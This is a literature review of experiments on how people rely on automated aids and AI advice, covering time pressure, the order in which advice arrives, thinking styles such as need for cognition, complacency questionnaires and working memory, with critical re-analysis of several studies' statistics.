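In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a theory of anchoring to predict that people with little time will stay too close to an AI's answer. In this theory, people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it until they reach something plausible, but stop too soon if time is short. To test this, the researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers replaced the AI's correct prediction with a wrong one. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

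In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10 per cent of the time, whatever the time limit. Hurried participants therefore seem to have relied on the AI's answer rather than guessed, since guessing would have made them disagree more often in these cases too. But nobody took the test without the AI, so it is unclear how many of the eight cases people would have got wrong on their own in 10 seconds.

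Relying on the aid under time pressure can improve performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, an early experiment with a simulated drone, hurried participants depended more on an aid that helped them detect targets. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it would have.

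Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short, but their problem-solving strategies did not clearly change.

### Advice before or after a first look

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, ran two experiments in which people screened X-ray images of luggage. Participants had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. Some worked without an aid, some with a highly reliable one and some with a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in the first experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the second.

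When the advice came first, time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. When it came second, time pressure harmed performance only among people without an aid; even the less reliable aid prevented the harm. Unlike in Rice and Keller's study, time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

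The order may have mattered because the time limit applied to the inspection. People who saw the advice first had to check it against the image within the same 4.5 seconds. Those who saw it second could apparently consider it after the inspection and adopt it if their hurried look had been inconclusive. However, the two orders were tested in separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

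The second experiment also doesn't show that people relied on the aid more when they were hurried. Suppose people's own accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent under time pressure, the aid is always 90 per cent accurate, and people adopt its answer in a random half of cases. Their final accuracy then falls only from 90 to 85 per cent, even though their reliance hasn't changed.

Three related experiments recorded how much of each image people examined. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices used a mouse to uncover small parts of an image. They had either 5 or 10 seconds, and in half the trials an aid that was 85 per cent accurate gave its advice first. Under the 5-second limit, participants detected weapons less well and uncovered less of the bags without weapons. The aid made performance slightly worse overall, which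 the researchers attribute to its moderate reliability.

Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a similar method in the other two experiments. People looked for target letters hidden in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made them worse at the task when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. They also searched less with the aid, so its advice presumably reached them before they had finished looking. If so, advice does not have to come second to protect people from the effects of a deadline, and the aid's reliability may matter as much as the order.

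People searched less under time pressure too, which supports the idea that deadlines reduce checking. But they still did worse than the aid alone, so they must have rejected some of its good advice.

Showing people the aid's reasoning might help them check its advice faster. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, where people accepted or rejected automated recommendations for assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. Participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds rather than 25. Showing more of the reasoning made their decisions more accurate, but it didn't reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Hurried participants may not have had enough time to take in the extra information.

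### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders more directly. In the larger of its two experiments, 316 online participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying sets of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Half the participants saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien, although they could keep working after the countdown reached zero.

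| Assistance | Flawed advice matched, without and with timers | Accuracy score, without and with timers | Seconds per alien, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 |
| Advice first | 41%, 59% | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 |
| Advice after a first answer | 36%, 44% | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 |

The timers made people's answers match flawed advice significantly more often when the advice came first. The increase was smaller, and not clearly distinguishable from chance, when people had to answer before seeing the advice. The two increases don't differ clearly from each other, so they are not good evidence that answering first protects hurried people. The gap between them is about 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −7 to 27, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

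Some of the increase may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People working alone sometimes choose an inferior medicine, probably more often when hurried, so some would have matched the flawed advice anyway.

Time pressure sharply reduced accuracy among people without the AI but hardly affected it among those who had the AI, whether they saw its advice before or after answering. Hurried people who saw the advice first were also much faster than those who had to answer first. At the average speeds in the table, they would have finished about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, against 22 for the other group. Multiplying these totals by the accuracy scores gives about 22 points against 17, so the people who saw the advice first would have treated more aliens correctly, even though they copied more mistakes.

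In their other experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When people saw the advice first, the timers raised the rate of matching flawed advice only from 51 to 56 per cent, which was not significant. People who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were gone. Experiments in which everyone works both with and without time pressure, like Rieger and Manzey's, may therefore underestimate its effect.

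The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision people have to hurry. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separates the time people had to give a first answer from the time they had to revise it after seeing an AI's suggestion. Shortening the first period had different effects in different tasks. Shortening the second usually made people follow the AI less, according to Swaroop and colleagues' summary.

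*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, summarises research as showing that people follow advice less blindly when they have enough time after seeing it. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since people with more time could accept more advice overall while getting better at spotting the bad advice. But giving people longer to revise an answer doesn't always make them follow an AI less.

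Perhaps a deadline makes people more likely to keep whichever answer they already have. If the AI's answer comes first, hurried people may not have time to move away from it, as in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. If they answer first and then have to revise in a hurry, they may keep their own answer. This would explain several of the results, though not the slight rise that Swaroop and colleagues found when the advice came second.

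In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. They reported no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked, with or without AI advice. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time, which the researchers take as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. But people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having relied on the AI, and the share of attacks doesn't measure how often participants followed its advice.

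### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a task they do routinely. The participants judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's prediction. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown. The predictions came from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made larger errors on the rest.

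Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) describe what appears to be the same experiment in an earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They set the ten-second limit to match the average time per image of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. Their average confidence when using the AI was almost the same with the countdown (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65), so the limit may not have felt very severe.

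In the tally of negative consultations, an estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent, the share needed for one kind of DNA test, as the true figure.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error on all images, without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
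| Average error on all images, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI, but they moved to the wrong side of the 25 per cent line 38 times after wrong advice and to the right side only 29 times after good advice. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

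The evidence for greater severity is weak. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, treating the cases as independent, runs from about 4 points lower under time pressure to 21 points higher. The identical counts are not strong evidence that frequency stayed the same, either. By a similar calculation, the true rate could have risen or fallen by about 4 percentage points, more than half of the observed rate of 7 per cent.

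The countdown applied to the same images in both rounds, so the hurried experts also made their first estimates under time pressure, and those estimates were somewhat less accurate on average. If fewer of them were on the correct side of the line, the hurried experts had fewer correct answers to abandon, and the 19 they abandoned would be a larger share of the total.

A bigger problem is that the round without AI always came first and the experts never repeated it. A pathologist who estimates 22 per cent one day might well estimate 28 per cent two weeks later without any advice. If the true figure is 20 and the AI predicts 40, this ordinary inconsistency would look like a negative consultation. Practice could also explain some of the improvement in the second round. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how much estimates change without it.

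Inconsistency also affects the measure of reliance. Suppose an expert ignores the AI's prediction of 60 but estimates 40 in the first round and 50 in the second. The estimate moved by 10 and ended 10 away from the prediction, so the reliance score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Haste probably makes people less consistent, and this alone could raise the average score. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but that doesn't show that the AI caused it.

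Rosbach and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much weight the experts gave to the AI's prediction and to their own first estimate. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Regression takes the direction of each change into account, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem. If hurried first estimates are more erratic, they will predict the second ones less well. The AI's prediction will then seem to matter more, because the prediction and the expert's second look both reflect what is in the image.

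### More weight on the advice, but no more errors

Even if hurried experts did give the AI more weight, they would not necessarily have made more negative consultations. Suppose the true figure is 20 per cent, the AI wrongly predicts 40, and the cutoff between correct and incorrect is 25. The table shows what happens to three experts' estimates if the weight they give the advice rises from 0.48 to 0.54.

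| First estimate | Final estimate, weight 0.48 | Final estimate, weight 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28.6 (wrong) | 29.9 (wrong) |
| 10 | 24.4 (correct) | 26.2 (wrong) |
| 2 | 20.2 (correct) | 22.5 (correct) |

All three experts move further towards the bad advice, but only one makes a new negative consultation. The expert who started at 18 would have crossed the line anyway, and now ends up slightly further past it. A count of errors changes only when the extra weight given to the advice carries someone across the line, so it can easily miss a small change in reliance.

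The same arithmetic casts doubt on Rosbach and colleagues' explanation for the larger errors, that hurried experts relied more on the AI. An increase of 0.06 in the weight moves an estimate by 6 per cent of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Even if the two were 100 points apart, the estimate would move only 6 points, but the average error rose by 8.4. For the explanation to hold, reliance would have to have risen much more in those cases than it did on average. Chance or a different mix of images seems at least as likely.

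In their earlier paper, Rosbach and colleagues also found that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, which here means accepting the AI's prediction more readily when it is close to one's own first estimate. In a selected set of cases with inaccurate final estimates, the final estimate was further from the AI's prediction when the first estimate had been further from it. The slope of this relationship was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

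But a smaller slope is also what greater reliance would produce. The formula for the weight of advice can be rearranged as

final estimate − advice = (1 − weight) × (first estimate − advice)

so slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. The finding that hurried experts showed less confirmation bias is therefore largely the finding that they relied more on the AI, expressed in another way. It shouldn't count as separate evidence.

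### Experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues also compared experts' reliance on the AI across four levels of experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15). Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.09), which implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. However, the least experienced group had only two participants, while the most experienced had 15.

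This resembles Goddard's finding that more experienced general practitioners changed their prescriptions less often. In both experiments, resisting the aid could mean ignoring good advice as well as bad. Experienced pathologists may also be more consistent between rounds, which would lower their reliance scores whatever they thought of the AI.

Experts who were more confident in their first estimate relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on the five-point scale, though the effect was of borderline significance (p = 0.05). Reliance was 0.08 higher for each point of confidence in the final estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may align their decisions with it more. But the experts rated this confidence after entering the final estimate, so those who had moved towards the AI's prediction may have felt more confident because they now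 agreed with it.

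## Thinking styles and responses to advice

People who get the same advice in the same conditions respond differently. Some of the general practitioners in Goddard's study never gave up a correct prescription, and some of the students in Lyell and colleagues' study always opened the drug reference while others never did. They may have differed in how much they knew, how much they cared about the task, or their cognitive style, such as whether they habitually stop to think about what they read. The early studies of learning style and decision strategy that Goddard reviewed could not test whether cognitive style explains such differences, but several recent experiments come closer.

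### Where style could make a difference

In Goddard's case of the infected elbow, where the aid recommended only a painkiller, a doctor's thinking style could matter at four points. A reflective doctor might think of an infection before reading the advice, while another might wait for the advice. The reflective doctor might then notice that the advice leaves the patient's fever unexplained, look up the treatment, and change the prescription only for good reasons.

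These steps affect reliance differently. A doctor who has already formed a view will probably rely less on all advice, good and bad. Noticing a conflict and checking it help a doctor reject bad advice specifically. Enjoying thinking could even do harm at the last step, because a thoughtful person can also come up with a good argument for a wrong recommendation.

Psychologists often explain such differences with dual-process theory, in which a fast, intuitive process supplies most answers and a slow, deliberate one takes over when something seems wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a refinement by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who separates the capacity for deliberate reasoning from the disposition to use it, which is cognitive style.

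### Need for cognition and cognitive reflection

Need for cognition, which the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982, is the most common measure of this disposition. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Some statements instead describe a preference for tasks that take little thought.

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question an answer that comes quickly to mind. Researchers measure it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. Many people think of day 5, but the answer is day 9, because the starter doubles to fill the jar on the last day.

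The reflection test also measures ability, because people score only for correct answers. Someone who distrusts "day 5" but can't work out the correct answer gets the same mark as someone who never doubted it. Someone who has seen the puzzle before can score without reflecting. If people with high scores resist wrong advice, they may be more reflective, better at arithmetic or both.

### Relying less and judging better

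Romeo and Conti name "cognitive profile" among the factors that interact with automation bias. That could mean that style affects how much people rely on advice, how well they tell good advice from bad, or how much they benefit from attempts to help them. A simple model separates the first two:

chance of following advice = a + b × (advice is wrong) + c × (style) + d × (style × advice is wrong)

If c is negative and d is zero, people with a high score follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong, so they avoid some errors but miss some useful corrections. If d is negative, a high score reduces reliance more when the advice is wrong, as better judgement would. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Testing the claim about who benefits from help requires another term, for the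 interaction between thinking style and the researchers' intervention.

People can rely more on advice with little change in how well they tell correct advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice 67.8 per cent of the time with one version of an interface and 77.4 per cent with another. They followed wrong advice 56.2 and 64.6 per cent of the time, respectively. The second version raised both rates but barely changed the gap between them, which went from about 12 points to 13. In a study that counted only errors after wrong advice, the first version would have appeared to make people more discerning.

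### Prompts to think first

The best-known evidence on need for cognition comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which aimed to reduce over-reliance with "cognitive forcing functions". These interrupt quick decisions and push people to think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In its errors, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

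- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to give their own answer first and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion straight away agreed with it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people given one of the prompts. The prompts raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People working without the AI chose the right answer 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the prompts undid only part of the harm.

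However, the prompts did not improve overall performance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that agreement with the AI when it was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled out much of the gain on the questions it got wrong. Some of the reduction in over-reliance may also have come from people who never clicked the button and so never saw the wrong suggestion. The three prompts did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

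### Who benefited from the prompts

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median of a four-item need-for-cognition score. They worried that prompts to think might mostly help people who already liked thinking. The table shows how often each group agreed with the AI's choice of ingredient. The figures for correct advice are estimates from the published averages.

| Need for cognition | Design | Agreed with correct advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Gap |
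|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Immediate advice | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High | Prompts | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Low | Immediate advice | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low | Prompts | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the prompts helped the high scorers more, but they tested each group separately and did not test whether the effects differed. Agreement with wrong advice fell by 20 percentage points among the high scorers, which was statistically significant, and by 13 points in the other group, which was not. Based on the published standard errors, the 7-point difference between these drops has a rough 95 per cent interval from −15 to 29, so the prompts may have helped both groups equally.

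The high scorers gained more on the full decision, which included choosing a good replacement. After wrong advice, their success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the low scorers' rose from 3 to 6 per cent. The interval for the difference between these gains, about −2 to 14 points, also includes zero. An experiment needs many more people to show who benefits than to show that people benefit on average. When a sample is split into equal halves, the margin of error for the difference between their benefits is about twice the margin for the average benefit, so detecting a difference as large as the average benefit would take roughly four times as many participants.

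The table also shows that, with immediate advice, people who enjoyed thinking agreed with wrong advice much more often than the others did, which doesn't fit the usual idea about thinking styles. They also agreed more with correct advice, so they relied on the AI more but weren't noticeably better at telling when it was wrong.

When immediate advice was wrong, the low scorers chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor suggested by the AI in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the high scorers. Some of the low scorers may have been paying little attention to the AI or the meal. The researchers had excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, but less obvious carelessness could have remained. If so, the questionnaire may partly have separated attentive workers from inattentive ones.

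High scorers also trusted the AI less with the prompts than with immediate advice (3.56 against 3.89 out of 5) and liked using it less, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed. If a designer dropped the prompts because users complained, those complaints might therefore have come mainly from people the prompts had helped.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way of changing how people use advice. Its 455 online participants chose answers to eight personal-finance problems and could change each answer after hearing from an AI. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input would be valuable, and it gave this group no advice on two of the middle four problems. The other group got advice on every problem. Both groups got advice on the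 last two problems, and the researchers counted how often people adopted it.

| Self-rated financial expertise | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. It depended on how expert people thought they were, since their actual accuracy on the earlier problems did not change the effect of abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people found it tiring to keep comparing their own judgement with the AI's, and that abstention gave them some relief. Confident people reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

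The experiment provides no evidence about cognitive style. The researchers measured need for cognition with three questions at the end, but only for exploratory purposes, and they did not test whether it changed the effect of abstention. Need for cognition could explain part of the result, because people who like complex problems may also consider themselves good with money. The AI's advice was also never wrong, so accepting more of it could not have led people into error.

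### Arguing with a chatbot

Jones and colleagues found a link between need for cognition and reliance on advice. In their first three experiments, university students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. The advice usually came from a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, though some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint. Among students who disagreed with the advice at first, those with a higher need for cognition were less likely to switch to the advised answer. The difference was 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in need for cognition. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people.

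That is a small effect in experiments where persuasion was often easy. In the first two, the chatbot persuaded over 84 per cent of students in the final conversation, which covered the question they had been least sure about. The evidence is also a little fragile. The questionnaire measured ten traits, and after a correction for testing all of them, the link between need for cognition and changed answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), though the link with changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009).

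Jones and colleagues suggest that students who disliked effort were less willing to work through the chatbot's dense arguments. If so, need for cognition should matter more when those arguments are wrong. Their analysis adjusted for whether the advisor was right but did not test whether the trait's effect depended on it. The result therefore supports the claim that thinking style predicts reliance on advice, but it does not establish whether thinking style predicts how well students judge that advice.

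Students who rated themselves as more expert in a field got more of its questions right at first, but they were no harder to persuade.

### Asking for help and accepting it

Unlike most studies, Shaw and Nave's experiments separate the decision to consult an AI from the decision to accept its answer. In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory answered seven puzzles from a reflection test. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others.

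People without the chatbot got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those who could use it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was not. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they adopted its answer 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

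Need for cognition seemed to matter mainly when people decided whether to consult the chatbot. The odds of consulting it were about 35 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase on the scale. Among people who consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they adopted its answer, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an important effect (odds ratio 0.74, 95 per cent interval 0.36 to 1.51).

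Fluid intelligence, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute reasoning test, was much more clearly related to the second decision. Each standard deviation increase in fluid intelligence was associated with 77 per cent lower odds of adopting a wrong answer. People with a high need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty, adopted the chatbot's answers more readily, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.036).

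People with a higher need for cognition also got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. That could be because they consulted it less, or because they were better at the puzzles to begin with. Consulting it less would also have meant missing some of the large benefit of accurate answers.

The same problem affects the paper's broader conclusion. Shaw and Nave report that, across three experiments with 1,372 people, those with a lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence showed more "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They measure surrender mainly by the gap between people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Someone who never opens the chatbot will have no such gap on average, even if they would have judged its answers poorly.

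One study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), measured judgement more directly and had the opposite result. It asked people to say whether an AI's writing plans and drafts contained errors, and those who scored higher on open-minded thinking were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72). One guess is that people who are willing to consider other views also give flawed plans the benefit of the doubt. The type of prompt also mattered. People missed the most errors with a "what if" prompt and the fewest with one about assumptions, which suggests that a prompt to think does not necessarily direct attention to the right thing.

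### What a short questionnaire can measure

These studies used very short scales: three items in Wolczynski and colleagues' study, four in Buçinca and colleagues' and five in Shaw and Nave's. Short scales tend to measure a trait less reliably, which makes its correlations with other variables look weaker. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the reliability is 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.23 on average. Weak or null results therefore don't show that style is unimportant. A short scale can still be reliable, as Wolczynski and colleagues' was (0.88), but three similar questions may cover only part of the trait.

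Relying on self-description is a more serious weakness, partly because of when the researchers asked for it. Buçinca and colleagues gave the questionnaire halfway through the task, and the other three teams that measured need for cognition gave it at the end. Someone who has just struggled with seven puzzles, or let a chatbot solve them, may be less likely to say they enjoy hard problems, so the behaviour could be influencing the score. Beck and colleagues avoided this in their study of attitudes to AI by surveying some participants a week beforehand.

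The participants were also mostly students or people paid to take part in online studies. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared online participants with trained tutors on decisions about teaching. When an AI gave a wrong label without explanation, the online group made the wrong decision 76 per cent of the time and the tutors 66 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the online participants seem to have been more easily misled rather than simply worse at the task. Studies of online participants may therefore overestimate over-reliance among trained staff. The study did not compare thinking styles, so it is unknown whether their effect also differs between the two groups.

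Education and intelligence are the hardest factors to separate from thinking style. High scorers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did much better overall, completing 44 per cent of the decisions correctly against 23 per cent for low scorers. They may have known more about food or reasoned better, but the researchers did not test ability, so they could not check. Most participants had attended college or were still enrolled, which limits what the study can show about people with less education.

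Shaw and Nave also measured intelligence, and its correlation with need for cognition was small (no correlation among their measures was larger than 0.19 in either direction). In their sample, need for cognition was therefore not just a measure of intelligence. But intelligence better predicted who would reject a wrong answer after requesting it. To find out whether need for cognition improves that prediction, researchers would need to measure both traits before the task, include both in one model, and test whether each matters more when the advice is wrong.

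## Attitudes to automation, working memory and their interaction with workload

A student who never opened the drug reference in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment may have disliked effortful thinking, assumed that computers are accurate, or struggled to keep a patient's details in mind while reading. The first would be a difference in cognitive style, the second in attitude, and the third in ability. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital can correct a mistaken belief about its software more easily than it can improve its doctors' memories.

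Attitudes and abilities could also change the effect of workload. A busy shift might make some people much more dependent on an aid while hardly affecting others, and an average across everyone would not show this difference.

### Measuring complacency potential

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, introduced a questionnaire to measure "complacency potential", meaning attitudes that might lead someone to check automation too little. They wrote 100 statements about automation, partly based on pilots' incident reports, and kept 16, along with four fillers to catch careless answers. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so total scores on the 16 run from 16 to 80. One statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Others concern computer-aided surgery, library card catalogues and programming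 a video recorder.

None of the published statements is about how often a person checks a machine. Singh and colleagues argued that favourable attitudes create only a potential for complacency, which turns into complacent behaviour under conditions such as high workload, fatigue or inexperience with the equipment. Their theory therefore predicts an interaction, in which high scorers suffer more from heavy workload than low scorers do. Singh and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether scores predict behaviour.

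The 139 students who completed the questionnaire scored 58 on average, and the 44 who answered it again three months later gave similar answers (a correlation of 0.87). Singh and colleagues also reported an internal reliability of 0.90, which would mean that the statements measured much the same thing, but this figure is incompatible with their own factor analysis. The strongest pattern in the answers accounted for 19.1 per cent of the variation across 16 statements, equivalent to the variation in 3.05 statements. The reliability could therefore be at most (16 ÷ 15) × (1 − 1 ÷ 3.05), or about 0.72.

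The evidence that scores predict behaviour began with an experiment on only 24 people. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* compared their scores with how well they noticed faults that an automated system had missed. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that what seems to be the same study found a modest relationship. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the estimate was imprecise.

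Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave 12 of the original statements to 475 online workers. The answers fitted neither the four-part structure that Singh and colleagues had proposed nor a single scale. Merritt and colleagues also wrote ten new statements, many of them about being busy, and these formed two scales. One covers handing work to machines ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload"), and the other covers watching them ("It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running").

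The two new scales, one about handing work to a machine and one about monitoring it, were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.14), so a person can be keen to hand over work and still intend to watch the machine. The 1993 questionnaire correlated 0.54 with the scale about handing over work but only 0.05 with the monitoring scale, so it seems to measure enthusiasm for automation more than a tendency to leave it unchecked.

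Only the monitoring scale predicted how often people said they would check automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. The coefficient was −0.42, or −0.38 after accounting for the other measured attitudes. Merritt and colleagues write in one passage that high scorers were less complacent, but the wording of the scale's statements and the paper's discussion section suggest the opposite.

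This is weak evidence about behaviour. Someone who has just agreed that automation needs little attention will naturally say they would seldom check it, and nobody observed what these people did with a real system. The imagined situations were also all busy, so the results can't show whether high scorers would check more if they had time.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

A person's general view of machines may matter less than how they rate a particular machine against themselves. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray explained the choice between automation and manual control as a balance between trust in the automation and confidence in one's own ability. People tend to use the automation when their trust in it is greater than their self-confidence, and to do the task by hand when it is not:

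tendency to use automation = trust − self-confidence

This simple version of the theory predicts that even if heavy workload lowers everyone's self-confidence equally, it will change the behaviour only of people who were already close to switching to the automation. Suppose people rate their trust in the automation and their self-confidence out of 10, and the drop in self-confidence is two points. Someone with a trust of 6 and a self-confidence of 7 switches to the automation. Someone with a trust of 8 and a self-confidence of 4 was already using it, and someone with a trust of 3 and a self-confidence of 8 still does the task by hand.

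*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which Victor Riley varied students' workload. The students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could let the computer do the sorting. About 35 per cent used the automation under normal conditions, and only 50 per cent under high workload. Use did not fall after the automation failed, and in a later experiment a third of pilots kept using it throughout the failure.

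Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, found less support for the balance theory. In her experiment, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and liking for it were related to both use and monitoring. Self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a task well, had no significant effect, alone or in combination with trust. Students who wanted to reduce their mental effort did not differ significantly from the others either, which counts somewhat against the idea that people rely on automation to avoid thinking.

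The balance theory also applies better to aids that people choose to use than to aids that give advice unprompted. It explains why a person would turn on an autopilot or hand a task to a computer, but a doctor who sees an alert on screen did not choose to receive it and must decide what to do with the advice. Even so, Goddard's general practitioners changed their decisions most when they trusted the aid and doubted themselves, although they rated their trust only after seeing all its advice.

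### Working memory and attention control

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People need it to compare an aid's advice with several readings, so those with poor working memory might find checking harder and be more tempted to accept the advice.

Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, tested whether differences in working memory could explain why older people sometimes depend too much on automation. They varied how much of the work the system took over (the degree of automation) and whether the system was right. People with better working memory performed better when the system was right, but everyone performed poorly when it was wrong.

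Working memory therefore seems to have helped these people use good automation without protecting them from bad automation. The failures may have been so hard to overcome that people differed little in how well they coped. Pak and colleagues tested only older adults, so a good working memory might still protect younger ones. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, fluid intelligence did predict who would reject wrong answers.

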